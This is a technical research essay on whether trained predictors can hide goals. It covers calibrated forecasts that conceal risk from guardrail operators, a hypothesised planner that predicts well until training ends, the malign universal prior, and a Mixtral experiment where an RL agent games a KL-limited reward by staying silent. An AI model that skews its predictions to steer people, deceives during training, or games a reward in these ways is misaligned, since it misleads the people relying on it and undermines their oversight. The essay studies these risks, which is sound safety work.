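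This part of the case is weaker than the five steps because it depends on each leak showing up in the training loss. It also fails for some predictors that porby names. He expects ordinary post-training to cause slight departures from the ideal, and he warns that heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards could instil goals that nobody can identify. He is also less confident about networks that do a lot of internal computation between input and output, since training constrains that computation less tightly.

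The most awkward exception porby gives is a predictor trained to predict one particular person perfectly. It outputs the true probabilities, so the five steps imply that it serves no further goal. Yet porby says it is not goal agnostic, because people have preferences about the world and the predictor reproduces them.

### Predicted goals and the predictor's own goals

Accurate predictions of people have to include their goals. People write to persuade, entertain or sell, so a model that predicts their text well will produce text that does the same. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation LawZero, observes that language models often act like agents because they imitate humans, who are agents.

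When a model continues the record of a chess game between two strong players, its moves for White help White to win and its moves for Black help Black. If the record suggests that Black is a beginner, an accurate model will continue with a beginner's mistakes. The moves reflect the players' goals, which change when the input changes. If the model itself favoured White, it would overstate the probability of good moves for White and of blunders for Black. This bias would raise the model's loss.

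If a predictor models only one person, that person's goals appear in every output. Letting it act in the person's place would have much the same consequences as letting the person act, so porby does not count it as goal agnostic. But it is not goal-directed in the sense used here, because accurate prediction fully explains its behaviour. porby's broader definition is more useful for judging whether a system is dangerous, while the narrower one used here is more useful for asking whether prediction errors could serve a goal.

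Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with log loss is not, because the loss treats every class alike. Doubling the weight on one class during training gives the classifier a preference. If the true probability of that class is q, the classifier minimizes the weighted loss by reporting 2q/(1 + q), so it would report a 30% chance as 46%.

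This definition helps sort the biases found in experiments. An overconfident yes/no classifier that exaggerates "yes" and "no" equally preserves the symmetry between them. The weighted classifier breaks that symmetry, and the preference comes from whoever chose the weights. Because the definition includes "all else being equal", disasters should be compared only with equally rare good events, as in the earlier insurance example.

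By the same definition, a language model trained to match a body of human text is not goal-directed relative to that text. Fornasiere and colleagues add that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it can easily make the model goal-directed.

They also want to keep the goals of the people who wrote the training data from distorting factual answers. Their method, contextualisation, attaches a source to each statement in the data. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this, which is true even though the claim is false. The model then has to infer from all the evidence whether the claim itself is true. Users could ask only for facts, not for what some agent would do.

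### A calibrated predictor that hides a danger

The argument's five steps require exact probabilities. Perfect calibration is not enough, although people sometimes describe the ideal predictor as perfectly calibrated.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose using their predictor as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause harm. Suppose a fifth of the proposed actions carry a 10% risk of an accident and the rest carry none. A predictor that gives 2% every time is perfectly calibrated, since 2% of all the actions would lead to accidents. But if the operators block any action with a predicted risk of 5% or more, they will let every action through, including those with a 10% risk.

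A predictor can err in the other direction and still be calibrated. It could assign a 5% chance of an accident to all the risky actions and to an equal number of safe ones, and 0% to the rest. The table compares the results for 1,000 proposed actions, which would cause 20 accidents on average if the operators allowed them all.

| Predictor | Stated risk | Actions blocked | Accidents prevented | Excess Brier score |
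|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% for the 200 risky actions, 0% for the rest | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Hides the danger | 2% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Exaggerates the danger | 5% for 200 risky and 200 safe actions, 0% for the rest | 400 | 20 | 0.0010 |

All three predictors would pass any calibration test, given enough data. A calibrated predictor with a goal could therefore cause any number of actions from 0 to 400 to be blocked. The limit is 400 because 20 expected accidents spread over more actions would give an average risk below 5%.

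Training with a strictly proper scoring rule penalises this kind of vagueness. Always predicting 2% adds 0.033 nats of log loss per action, so training should lead the model to give risky and safe actions different probabilities if it can tell them apart. The argument's weakness is that it uses a calibration test as evidence that a finished predictor has no goal.

### How far a calibrated forecaster can persuade

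Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how much a forecaster with an interest in other people's decisions can gain while passing calibration tests. In their model, an expert knows the true probabilities and issues a forecast in each period. A decision-maker, who knows nothing about the process, compares past forecasts with what happened. As long as the expert passes this test, the decision-maker takes the forecasts at face value and chooses the action that is best if they are correct. An expert who fails incurs a penalty large enough that failing isn't worthwhile.

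In their example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A vaguer forecaster says only 60% or 40%. Over the example's ten days, it rains on three of the five days given 60% and two of the five given 40%, so the vague forecaster passes too. A forecaster who says 100% after wet days and 0% after dry ones fails, because the weather sometimes changes.

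The expert can merge days with different true probabilities by forecasting their average, but cannot make the forecasts more spread out than the true probabilities. For example, the expert can forecast 60% on two-thirds of the days when the true chance of rain is 80% and on one-third of the days when it is 20%, because the average chance on those days is 60%. Jain and Perchet prove that, when the long-run statistics of the process are stable, the forecasts that can pass the test in the long run are those that such merging can produce. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution of forecasts a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of honest forecasts.

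From this they derive the expert's highest possible long-run payoff. It equals the payoff in Bayesian persuasion, a standard economics problem in which someone commits in advance to a rule for what information to reveal. The expert in their model makes no such commitment, but the calibration test has the same effect.

In another example, a financial platform knows that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95% each day. Its users spend more time on the platform when its forecasts are vague, but precise forecasts improve its reputation. Depending on how strong these two motives are, its best policy can be to announce only 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it says 15% with a probability of 8/9 and 85% with a probability of 1/9. When the true chance is 95%, it does the reverse. The forecasts are calibrated, although on one day in nine they are on the wrong side of 50%. Measured against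 the true probabilities, this policy has a very large excess Brier score of 0.08, but the calibration test does not detect it.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can still pass calibration tests on it. Jain and Perchet compare such a forecaster with an informed one and find that information is valuable because it gives the informed forecaster more scope to forecast strategically. A more capable predictor would therefore have more room to influence people without losing its calibration.

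The people who rely on these forecasts might not notice anything wrong. Jain and Perchet prove that someone who always takes the best action for a calibrated forecast has no regret in the long run, meaning that they would not have done better by consistently responding to any given forecast with a different action. This applies to the guardrail's operators. When they see "2%", allowing the action is right by their own rule, and no other response to that forecast would suit them better. Regret does not measure what they lose by not knowing which actions are risky.

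Learning from experience doesn't necessarily protect people either. Jain and Perchet consider users who ignore the stated numbers and gradually shift to whichever action has worked best after each forecast. In one example, the expert sends two signals, "low" and "high", honestly for half of the game and then swaps their meanings. The users keep trusting the old meanings for a while, and the expert's average payoff is about 2.5, compared with 2 for the best policy that is calibrated.

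Real tests also allow some miscalibration. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies how a designer who wants to influence a user would best use a small permitted expected calibration error. When the designer's payoff depends only on what the user does, the best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is calibrated in between. Feng and Tang note that ordinary neural networks often show a similar pattern. A calibration plot with this shape is therefore not enough to tell whether the cause is overfitting or a goal of influencing the user's decisions.

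Both papers assume that the forecaster has a goal, and neither gives a reason to expect that training a predictor would create one. They do show that calibration would neither prevent such a goal from having effects nor reveal it. Step 5 of porby's argument therefore requires low excess loss, not just calibration. How much influence a given excess loss still allows has to be calculated separately.

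### Inputs that training never scores

Even zero excess loss would leave part of the argument open, because a predictor could still serve a goal on inputs unlike those in training. These might include news from after training or questions that only a much more capable system would receive. The five steps apply to a predictor that is accurate on every possible input, and no training process can check that.

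porby grants that such a predictor could exist but thinks that predictive training is very unlikely to produce it. Far from the training data, he expects increasingly chaotic outputs, with scattered patches that resemble one kind of agent or another. Since nothing in training would make these patches consistent with each other, he sees no reason for them to share a goal. The main exception he allows is a single hidden planner that controls the outputs everywhere.

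This expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed, because errors on unfamiliar inputs are not always chaotic. The image classifiers that Ovadia and colleagues tested became consistently overconfident on damaged images. Shared overconfidence is still very different from a shared goal, which would require errors in opposite directions in different situations, depending on which error served the goal.

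### Whether good prediction favours planning

The AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco has argued that a hidden planner is more likely than this suggests. He thinks the model that best predicts very hard data will probably be a consequentialist, which here means a system that considers every available means and chooses actions by their expected consequences.

He starts from the claim that a capable predictor has to manage its own computation. It must choose which parts of the input to examine, which calculations to do first, and when to stop and answer. A weather model might simulate the clouds over one important region in detail and approximate the rest. To predict how a mathematician will answer a hard question, a model may have to break the question into parts and solve them. Training shapes all these choices to reduce prediction error, so in effect the predictor plans, with accuracy as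 the objective.

Langosco then supposes that the predictor becomes capable enough to understand that people will act on its outputs. Influencing people, or the computer it runs on, would then be another way to reduce error. He thinks the system would naturally generalise by using any new ability for the objective its existing abilities already serve. In an extreme case, a system that predicts the images from a camera could take control of the camera and feed it a blank picture forever, which would be perfectly predictable. Langosco expects this by default but says it is not logically necessary.

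Critics replied that this assumes a fully formed planner and imagines using it for prediction. In practice, engineers fit a model to past data and then apply it to new cases. The model's outputs do not change that data, so training never rewards a prediction for its effects. If some part of the model gave a worse answer now to make later questions easier, the loss on the current answer would rise with no later benefit to offset it, and training would weaken that part.

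porby makes the same point about language models. Biasing one token to make later tokens easier to predict raises the loss on that token, and during training the following text stays the same whatever the model predicted. Later tokens do shape the network's internal work on earlier ones, because most language models reuse that work, but this gives them no reason to misstate a probability. Things would be different if engineers rewarded a system for its total number of correct predictions over a long interaction. An early wrong answer that made the rest easier could then pay off.

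LawZero intends to make this feature of training a design rule. The rule, which Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that no update to the predictor may depend on the effects of its predictions. They add that a randomly initialised network is very unlikely to start with a persistent goal, since that would require many coordinated choices. Bengio and colleagues have tried to turn this argument into a proof.

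Langosco answers that training might not separate the two kinds of system. While a planner is too weak to influence anything, it predicts as a harmless model does. Once it understands that it is in training, it has a reason to keep predicting well until training ends. On this view, the harmless model never gets a lower loss than the planner. He acknowledges that he does not know which of two equally accurate models training would tend to produce.

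One critic objected that the same reasoning would support any strange behaviour after training. A model that predicted well in training and then crashed, or displayed a picture of a paperclip, would also have a perfect training loss. Nobody expects training to produce these models, so a perfect loss is no reason to expect the planner. Training also proceeds in small steps. Before a planner could reliably recognise training, it would sometimes fail to, and its manipulative answers would then raise the loss. Removing the planning about the outside world would be a simpler change than adding more planning to conceal it.

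porby breaks the hidden-planner scenario into conditions that would all have to hold. The network would have to rely on a general-purpose optimiser that is easy to point at a new target. The target would have to change from prediction to something else too quickly for training to reverse it. Afterwards the optimiser would have to predict as well as before, although its task had become harder. He doubts all three.

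For predictors trained only on fixed data, the critics' argument is stronger. Training adjusts a model's choices about what to compute because they affect the loss on the current example, but it gives no such signal for choices about influencing people. Langosco's argument depends on planning about what to compute turning into planning about how to influence people without any reward for doing so. But the comparison with a model that crashes is not quite fair, because a strong predictor might already contain general planning machinery, which would be a step towards influencing people but not towards crashing. The critics' point about gradual training also assumes that early attempts at influence would raise the loss enough for training to select against them.

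A predictor can also fail in a less dramatic way, without a hidden planner. Suppose a model predicts what people will do by inferring their goals and then planning towards them, and it is very good at planning but only fairly good at inferring goals. Asked to predict the strategy of a company that wants steady growth, it could mistake the aim for maximum short-term profit and return a detailed, effective plan for that. The errors in its prediction would all favour short-term profit, although neither the company nor the predictor had that goal. An exact predictor would not make this mistake, but a merely good one could, and someone who followed its plan would bring about that outcome.

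## How much influence a small prediction error can carry

A predictor with no excess loss has no room to influence anyone on inputs that training covers, but real predictors always have some excess loss. To bound the influence this loss allows, one can ask how far a predictor could raise or lower the probability of one kind of output for a given amount of excess loss.

### From excess loss to a limit on influence

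Choose any kind of output, such as documents that urge readers to buy a certain company's shares. Let e be the true probability of this kind and d the probability that the predictor gives it. The excess log loss is the sum of three parts:

- the KL divergence between the two-outcome distributions (e, 1 − e) and (d, 1 − d)
- e times the excess loss among outputs of this kind
- (1 − e) times the excess loss among all other outputs

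Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use the same split in one of their proofs. The second and third parts are never negative, so

excess loss ≥ e ln(e/d) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − d)).

The two sides are equal if the predictor makes no other error. When e is near zero, the right-hand side is about −ln(1 − d), which is roughly d when d is small.

Suppose one document in a billion is of this kind, but the predictor raises the share to 1%. A billion documents sampled from the predictor would then include about ten million of them instead of one. The error adds 0.01 nats of loss per document. A document of 1,000 tokens, at 2 nats per token, has a total loss of about 2,000 nats, so the increase is 0.0005%, about the size of the smallest improvement that a fitted correction gave the Pythia models.

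| Share of documents | Cost of giving this share to a one-in-a-billion kind | Cost as part of 2,000 nats | Cost of the opposite error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 nats | 0.00005% | 0.013 nats |
| 1% | 0.010 nats | 0.0005% | 0.15 nats |
| 10% | 0.105 nats | 0.005% | 1.7 nats |
| 50% | 0.693 nats | 0.035% | 9.7 nats |

In the opposite error, the kind really does make up the share in the first column, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a billion. This raises the loss far more, because log loss depends only on the probability given to what actually happens. If 1% of documents are of a kind that the predictor has nearly ruled out, the loss on each of them rises by 16 nats. If the predictor instead gives 1% to something that almost never happens, it has 1% less probability for everything else, which adds only 0.01 nats to the loss on each ordinary document. Training with log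 loss therefore discourages leaving out something real much more strongly than including something that almost never happens.

Sampling from the predictor can reveal a bias that barely affects the loss. A thousand sampled documents would include about ten that promote the shares, and someone who knew what to look for would probably notice them. The figure of 0.15 nats is the average evidence, per sampled document, that the text came from the predictor and not from the true distribution. But if the predictor raised the frequency of promotional documents only to one in a million, a tester would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

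Nobody knows the excess loss of a language model on ordinary text. If it were 0.01 nats per token, or half a percent of the total loss, it would come to 10 nats per 1,000-token document, and the bound would allow up to 99.995% of outputs to be of the unwanted kind. To keep that share below one in a million by this bound alone, engineers would need an excess loss below a millionth of a nat per document.

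### Errors in the cases that matter

A predictor can also have influence without anyone sampling from it, if people act on its probabilities. Consider again the guardrail whose operators block any action with a stated risk of 5% or more. If the true risk is 10% and the guardrail states 2%, the excess loss is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.02) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.98) ≈ 0.084 nats,

or 0.0064 on the Brier score. The operators allow an action that they would have blocked.

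If the guardrail makes this error on 1% of queries and none on the rest, the average penalty falls a hundredfold, to 0.00084 nats under the log score or 0.000064 under the Brier score. Over a million queries, the operators would still wrongly allow 10,000 actions, and about 1,000 of those would cause accidents.

The excess loss is even smaller when the true risk is close to the threshold. Stating a 6% risk as 4.9% adds about 0.0012 nats and also reverses the decision. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an example in which a user chooses between a safe option and a risky one. If the safe option succeeds 50% of the time and the risky one 45%, but the predictor gives the risky one 55%, the user picks the risky one and lowers their chance of success by five percentage points. The predictor's excess loss is 0.02 nats each time it forecasts that option.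 Halving the error would halve the harm to the user but cut the excess loss to a quarter, so the harm shrinks only with the square root of the excess loss.

A predictor with an average excess loss of ε can have an excess loss of ε/s on a share s of the inputs. Li and Teng prove a version of this for sequence predictors trained on data from many environments, meaning sources with different patterns. The ideal predictor weighs the environments by their shares of the training sequences and by how well each fits the sequence so far. If a trained predictor's average loss per sequence is η bits above the ideal, its total squared error, averaged over all environments, is at most 0.69η higher than the ideal predictor's. In a single environment that supplies a share w of the training sequences, however, the increase can be of the order of η/w.

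Their proof puts the errors in situations that rarely occur in training. For example, every sequence from a certain environment might begin with an opening that the ideal predictor expects in only one sequence in a million. If the 1,000 yes/no predictions after that opening are replaced with 50% probabilities, each replacement adds at most one bit of loss in one sequence in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. If sequences from that environment are fully predictable, all 1,000 replaced predictions are as uninformative as they can be.

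One remedy is to include more of the important cases in training. Li and Teng show that the limit for a group of environments depends on the group's share of the training data, however rare the group is in the world. For the same η, raising that share from one in a million to 1% shrinks the part of the limit due to imperfect training by a factor of 10,000. This requires engineers to know in advance which cases matter.

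Suwandi adds that a program that plans with a predictor will favor actions whose results the predictor overestimates, because it picks the action with the best predicted result. In one of his examples, an environment makes up 1% of training episodes, and the training data include a certain action 1% of the time. A planner in that environment that always takes this action meets the resulting situation 10,000 times as often as it occurred in training. The problem is worse still for an action that never appears in the training data, since errors about it add nothing to the loss.

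The bound gives the most influence that a certain loss permits, but none of this is evidence that training pushes a predictor towards errors with that much influence. Giving 1% of the probability to garbled text, which the models of LeBrun and colleagues also overestimated, would add the same 0.01 nats of loss, and so would countless other errors that serve nobody's purpose.

### The finite error of universal prediction

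There is a limit on the error that Solomonoff induction will ever make. Ray Solomonoff proposed this idealised predictor in the 1960s, and no real computer can run it exactly. It treats every computer program that can generate a sequence as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor averages the programs' predictions by weight, and after each observation it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that observation.

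Let μ be the true source of the data, K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and M the universal predictor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives Solomonoff's result from 1978 for sequences of zeros and ones:

Σ E[(M(xₜ | past) − μ(xₜ | past))²] < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant,

where the sum runs over every prediction the system will ever make.

The main step of the proof uses the fact that M is an average that includes the true source μ with a weight of about 2^−K(μ). M therefore gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of M exceeds that of μ by at most about K(μ) ln 2 nats, however long the sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states this limit for the total KL divergence, and the squared error is never larger than the divergence.

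If the shortest program for the true source is 1,000 bits long, the total excess loss is at most about 693 nats. Giving a probability of 1% to something certain to happen adds 4.6 nats of loss, so the predictor could make this mistake at most about 150 times. This bound does not limit when those mistakes occur.

It also applies only to the exact predictor. For a learned approximation with an excess of η bits, Li and Teng's limit adds a term of order η × 2^K(μ). If the source has a 30-bit program, the factor multiplying η is about a billion. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many sources.

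Program length depends on the programming language, so the weights do too. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that there is no truly universal prior, because any choice of starting weights expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. Changing the language adds only a constant to the bound, but that constant can be large and can determine which of two hypotheses starts with more weight.

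### A hostile hypothesis that waits

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign": some of its hypotheses could contain agents that predict accurately until a false prediction would benefit them. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, wrote a fuller account, and Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains why he came to take it more seriously. The argument runs as follows:

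1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws of physics.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of those universes, and a civilisation there may want to influence other universes.
3. That civilisation works out that people elsewhere might use the universal prior to make important decisions. It simulates those people's observations, so that its own universe becomes a hypothesis that fits their data.
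4. Just after an important decision, it makes its simulation depart from what would really happen. The prediction on which the people base that decision is then partly under its control.

The hostile program competes with an honest one, which must contain both the physics of the real universe and directions to the sensor that supplies the data. Those directions may be long, because the universal predictor has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer, so they must rule out other sources of data, such as the inside of a star. A civilisation that wants to influence decisions would look only at places where someone makes them, so the hostile program can omit part of the directions. A central dispute is whether this saves more length than describing the civilisation's universe adds.

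Suppose the hostile program starts with 1,000 times the weight of the honest one and no other program matters. Both make the same predictions for years, so their relative weights stay the same. At a chosen moment, the hostile program makes a false prediction, and the predictor gives what actually happens a probability of about 0.1%. This adds 6.9 nats of log loss, and the hostile program permanently loses its weight. The loss is 1% of the 693 nats that the limit on total error allows for a 1,000-bit source. Commenters on Wyeth's essay disagreed about whether this limit rules out hostile hypotheses. It restricts how often they can succeed, but one could still succeed when the stakes are highest.

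Wyeth lists many conditions that would all have to hold for the universal prior to be malign. The civilisation's universe has to be simple and produce life fairly early, since a very late time would take a long description to specify. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilisations attempting the same thing. Moments that are both important and simple to describe also become rarer over time, so the hypothesis loses weight, though perhaps very slowly. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

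Other critics doubt that the inhabitants could find out which part of their universe the program copies to its output. Without that knowledge, they could not choose which false prediction to send. Christiano replies that they could try many likely channels with little effort, and that even if their chance of guessing correctly is small, this lowers the weight of the hypothesis only modestly.

Another objection, from *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the civilisation must understand the prior well enough to control it, yet have less computing power than someone would need to use the prior directly. A reply to that essay accepts that the hostile hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor containing it, but argues that such differences in efficiency are common. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case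 of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument for a malign prior does not depend much on Solomonoff induction.

A more practical reply is to change how the predictor uses its hypotheses. Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) proposes a system that learns to imitate a person and asks that person for help whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. In the discussion that followed, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a simple version for yes/no predictions. She assumed that all the hostile hypotheses together have a starting weight of at most h, and that the true one has at least t. The system answers "yes" if the hypotheses favouring "yes" outweigh the others by more than h, because the hostile ones alone could not have changed the result. The same rule applies to "no". The system also answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks for help, which happens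 roughly ln(1/h) + h/t times.

If the hostile hypotheses have 1,000 times the weight of the true one, the system needs answers to about a thousand questions, which is manageable. Christiano thinks the ratio could well be 2^100 (about 10^30) or more, which would make the method useless. Cohen expects it to be much smaller. A hostile hypothesis has to compute the truth and also determine when to deceive, so he thinks the part that computes the truth should be simpler on its own. Christiano replies that a part can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

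This dispute is about a predictor that considers every program. Training a neural network produces one set of parameters, so the argument applies to the network only if training happens to find a hostile hypothesis.

### KL limits tied to a learned predictor

Small errors in a predictor matter more when engineers use the predictor to restrain another system. One example is the limit on KL divergence that keeps a new model close to its base model during reinforcement learning. The base model imitates people, so the limit is meant to stop the new model from doing things that people would never do.

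*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail even if the base model predicts people very well. Training makes KL(people‖base model) small, and the developers keep KL(new model‖base model) small, but keeping both small does not restrict KL(new model‖people). Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1%. This error adds only 0.01 nats to KL(people‖base model). If the new model copies the base model exactly, KL(new model‖base model) is zero, but KL(new model‖people) is infinite.

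The one-in-a-billion documents are a less extreme case. If the base model gives such documents a total probability of d, a model that always writes one has a divergence of −ln(d) from it. This is 20.7 nats if d is the true probability and 4.6 nats if d is 1%. The base model's error of 0.01 nats therefore removes 16 nats of protection.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a result for an ideal imitator that, like Solomonoff induction, considers every program as a hypothesis about how people behave. For each program, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising a reward. The second program is longer only because it has to describe the event, the reward, a search procedure and one further number that the proof needs. If this takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the second program at least a billionth of the weight of the first, and no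 data can change that ratio before the event occurs. After the event, a model can pursue the reward from then on with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 30 bits, or 21 nats. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

They tested part of this reasoning on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from December 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. The agent's reward was higher when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's total divergence from the base model over each 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

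With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, staying silent used few nats, because the base model assigned high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85%.

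A limit of 10 nats on total divergence from the base model lets a model always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the base model probably overestimated this behaviour. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the silences were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track the total divergence.

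The experiment used only seven runs, and it did not test the claim that behaviour with nearly the highest possible reward tends to be simple. The agent's goal came entirely from the reward. The base model contributed only by giving silence enough probability for the agent to exploit.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than a person to take a given action, so limiting divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from people. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they would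 hesitate to rely on an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic.

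## Predictions that change the outcomes they are scored on

The theorems so far assume that an event has a true probability before anyone predicts it, and so does porby's argument that an accurate predictor has no room for goals. A published forecast can break that assumption. Drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic take other roads, and customers who read that a bank may fail withdraw their money. Perdomo and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in 2020.

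Let f(p) be the chance of an event after someone publishes the prediction p. A fixed point is a prediction that is correct once published, meaning f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. If the absolute value of f's slope also stays below some constant less than 1, there is exactly one.

### The best-scoring report can be wrong

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a popular toy will sell out before a holiday. Some readers hurry to the shops when the forecast is high, so the chance is

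f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p.

The only fixed point is p = 0.375. The expected Brier score is the squared error (p − f)² plus the uncertainty f(1 − f), which here add up to 0.3 − 0.4p + 0.6p². The expected score is lowest at p = 1/3.

| Report | Chance of a sell-out afterwards | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 37.5% | 0 | 0.2344 | 0.2344 |
| 0.333 | 36.7% | 0.0011 | 0.2322 | 0.2333 |
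| 0.300 | 36.0% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.2340 |
| 0.250 | 35.0% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |

Reporting 1/3 instead of 0.375 adds an accuracy penalty of 0.0011 but reduces uncertainty by 0.0022, because sell-outs become slightly rarer and so easier to predict. A predictor that minimised its expected score perfectly would therefore understate the resulting chance of a sell-out by 3.3 percentage points. More data, capacity or training would not remove this bias, because the optimal report is itself biased. Log loss has nearly the same effect here, with a best report of about 0.337.

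The same bias can also favour sell-outs. If the chance of a sell-out were 0.5 + 0.2p, the fixed point would be 62.5% and the best report would be 66.7%, which would make sell-outs more common. In both cases, the score rewards making the likelier outcome even more likely, because that makes the world more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the toy forecast is the normal case. For a yes/no event and the Brier score, their condition for a best report strictly between 0 and 1 reduces to

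p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. If higher forecasts make the event more likely, the best report is further from 50% than the actual chance. If higher forecasts make it less likely, the best report is closer to 50%. The error vanishes only if small changes in the forecast have no effect or the best report is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a random f from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

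They also prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For every such rule and every point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response f that has this point as its only fixed point but gives some other report a better score. The proof starts from a world in which the event's probability always equals the reported one. All reports are then accurate, but some score better than others because the curve G that represents the rule is strictly convex. Pulling the probabilities slightly towards the chosen point makes it the only fixed point, but changes the scores so little that some other report still scores better than it.

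Stronger influence can have a drastic effect. If the chance of a sell-out were 0.075 + 0.8p, the fixed point would still be 37.5%, with an expected score of 0.234. But the best report would be zero, which would lower the chance of a sell-out to 7.5% and the expected score to 0.075. The report's inaccuracy would add only 0.006 to the score, while most of the uncertainty would be removed.

### How large the error can be

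Let L be the largest slope of f. For yes/no events, the error of the best report is at most L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22L under log loss. In the toy example, where the slope is 0.2, these limits are 10 and 4.5 percentage points. If L is below 1, the distance from the report to the fixed point is at most the error limit divided by 1 − L.

A designer who knows L can make the error on a yes/no event as small as they like by using an unusual scoring rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the report, but this makes training very uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point at a slope of 0.2, such a rule would penalise a small mistake near 75% about 22,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 25%. A model trained with it might learn little about events in the lower range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similarly tight guarantee has this kind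 of imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule, however impractical, can make the error arbitrarily small. Many different predictions would get the same score if they were accurate. If moving from one to another makes the world more predictable, the predictor can gain more score from that than it loses by being inaccurate. When L is small, the best possible bound on the error is proportional to L. This limit applies to language models, since next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible outcomes.

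Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated predictions with five outcomes, using 1,000 random linear responses. They found the best Brier report for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.100. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven would produce an error of this size. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.042 and 0.138.

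The errors depended somewhat more on where the fixed point lay than on how strongly predictions influenced outcomes. Reports tended to be less accurate when the fixed point was far from equal probabilities, which is consistent with the factor p − ½ in the yes/no formula. Large errors were common in the simulations, but the way outcomes responded to predictions was chosen at random, not taken from a real forecasting problem. Few individual predictions by a language model would shift an outcome as strongly as the simulated predictions did.

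### Training that ignores a prediction's effects

These results describe a predictor that chooses its report to get the best score, taking into account the report's effect on the world. Most training does not create that incentive. Treutlein and Hudson explain why in a post that later became an appendix to the same paper.

Changing a prediction alters the expected loss in two ways: it changes the loss for each outcome, and it changes how often each outcome occurs. For the Brier score, the derivative of the expected loss is

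2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term measures inaccuracy and the second measures the prediction's effect on the world. At p = 1/3 in the toy example, they are −0.067 and +0.067, so they cancel. Ordinary training treats the observed outcome as fixed, so it computes only the first term. Because that term is negative at 1/3, training raises the prediction to 0.375, where the term is zero.

Engineers call this a stop-gradient, after a software instruction that treats a quantity as constant when computing an update. Nobody needs to add the instruction here, because the software has no formula for how shoppers respond to a newspaper.

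Training on historical data removes the incentive even more completely, as Langosco's critics pointed out, but the model may still be wrong when people start to use it. Suppose sell-outs happened 30% of the time before the newspaper published any forecasts. A model trained on those years would predict 30%, and sell-outs would then happen 36% of the time. Retraining on the new data would raise the forecast to 36%, and further rounds would raise it to 37.2% and then 37.4%, approaching the fixed point. The early errors are systematic, but they arise because the old data contain no information about the forecast's effect.

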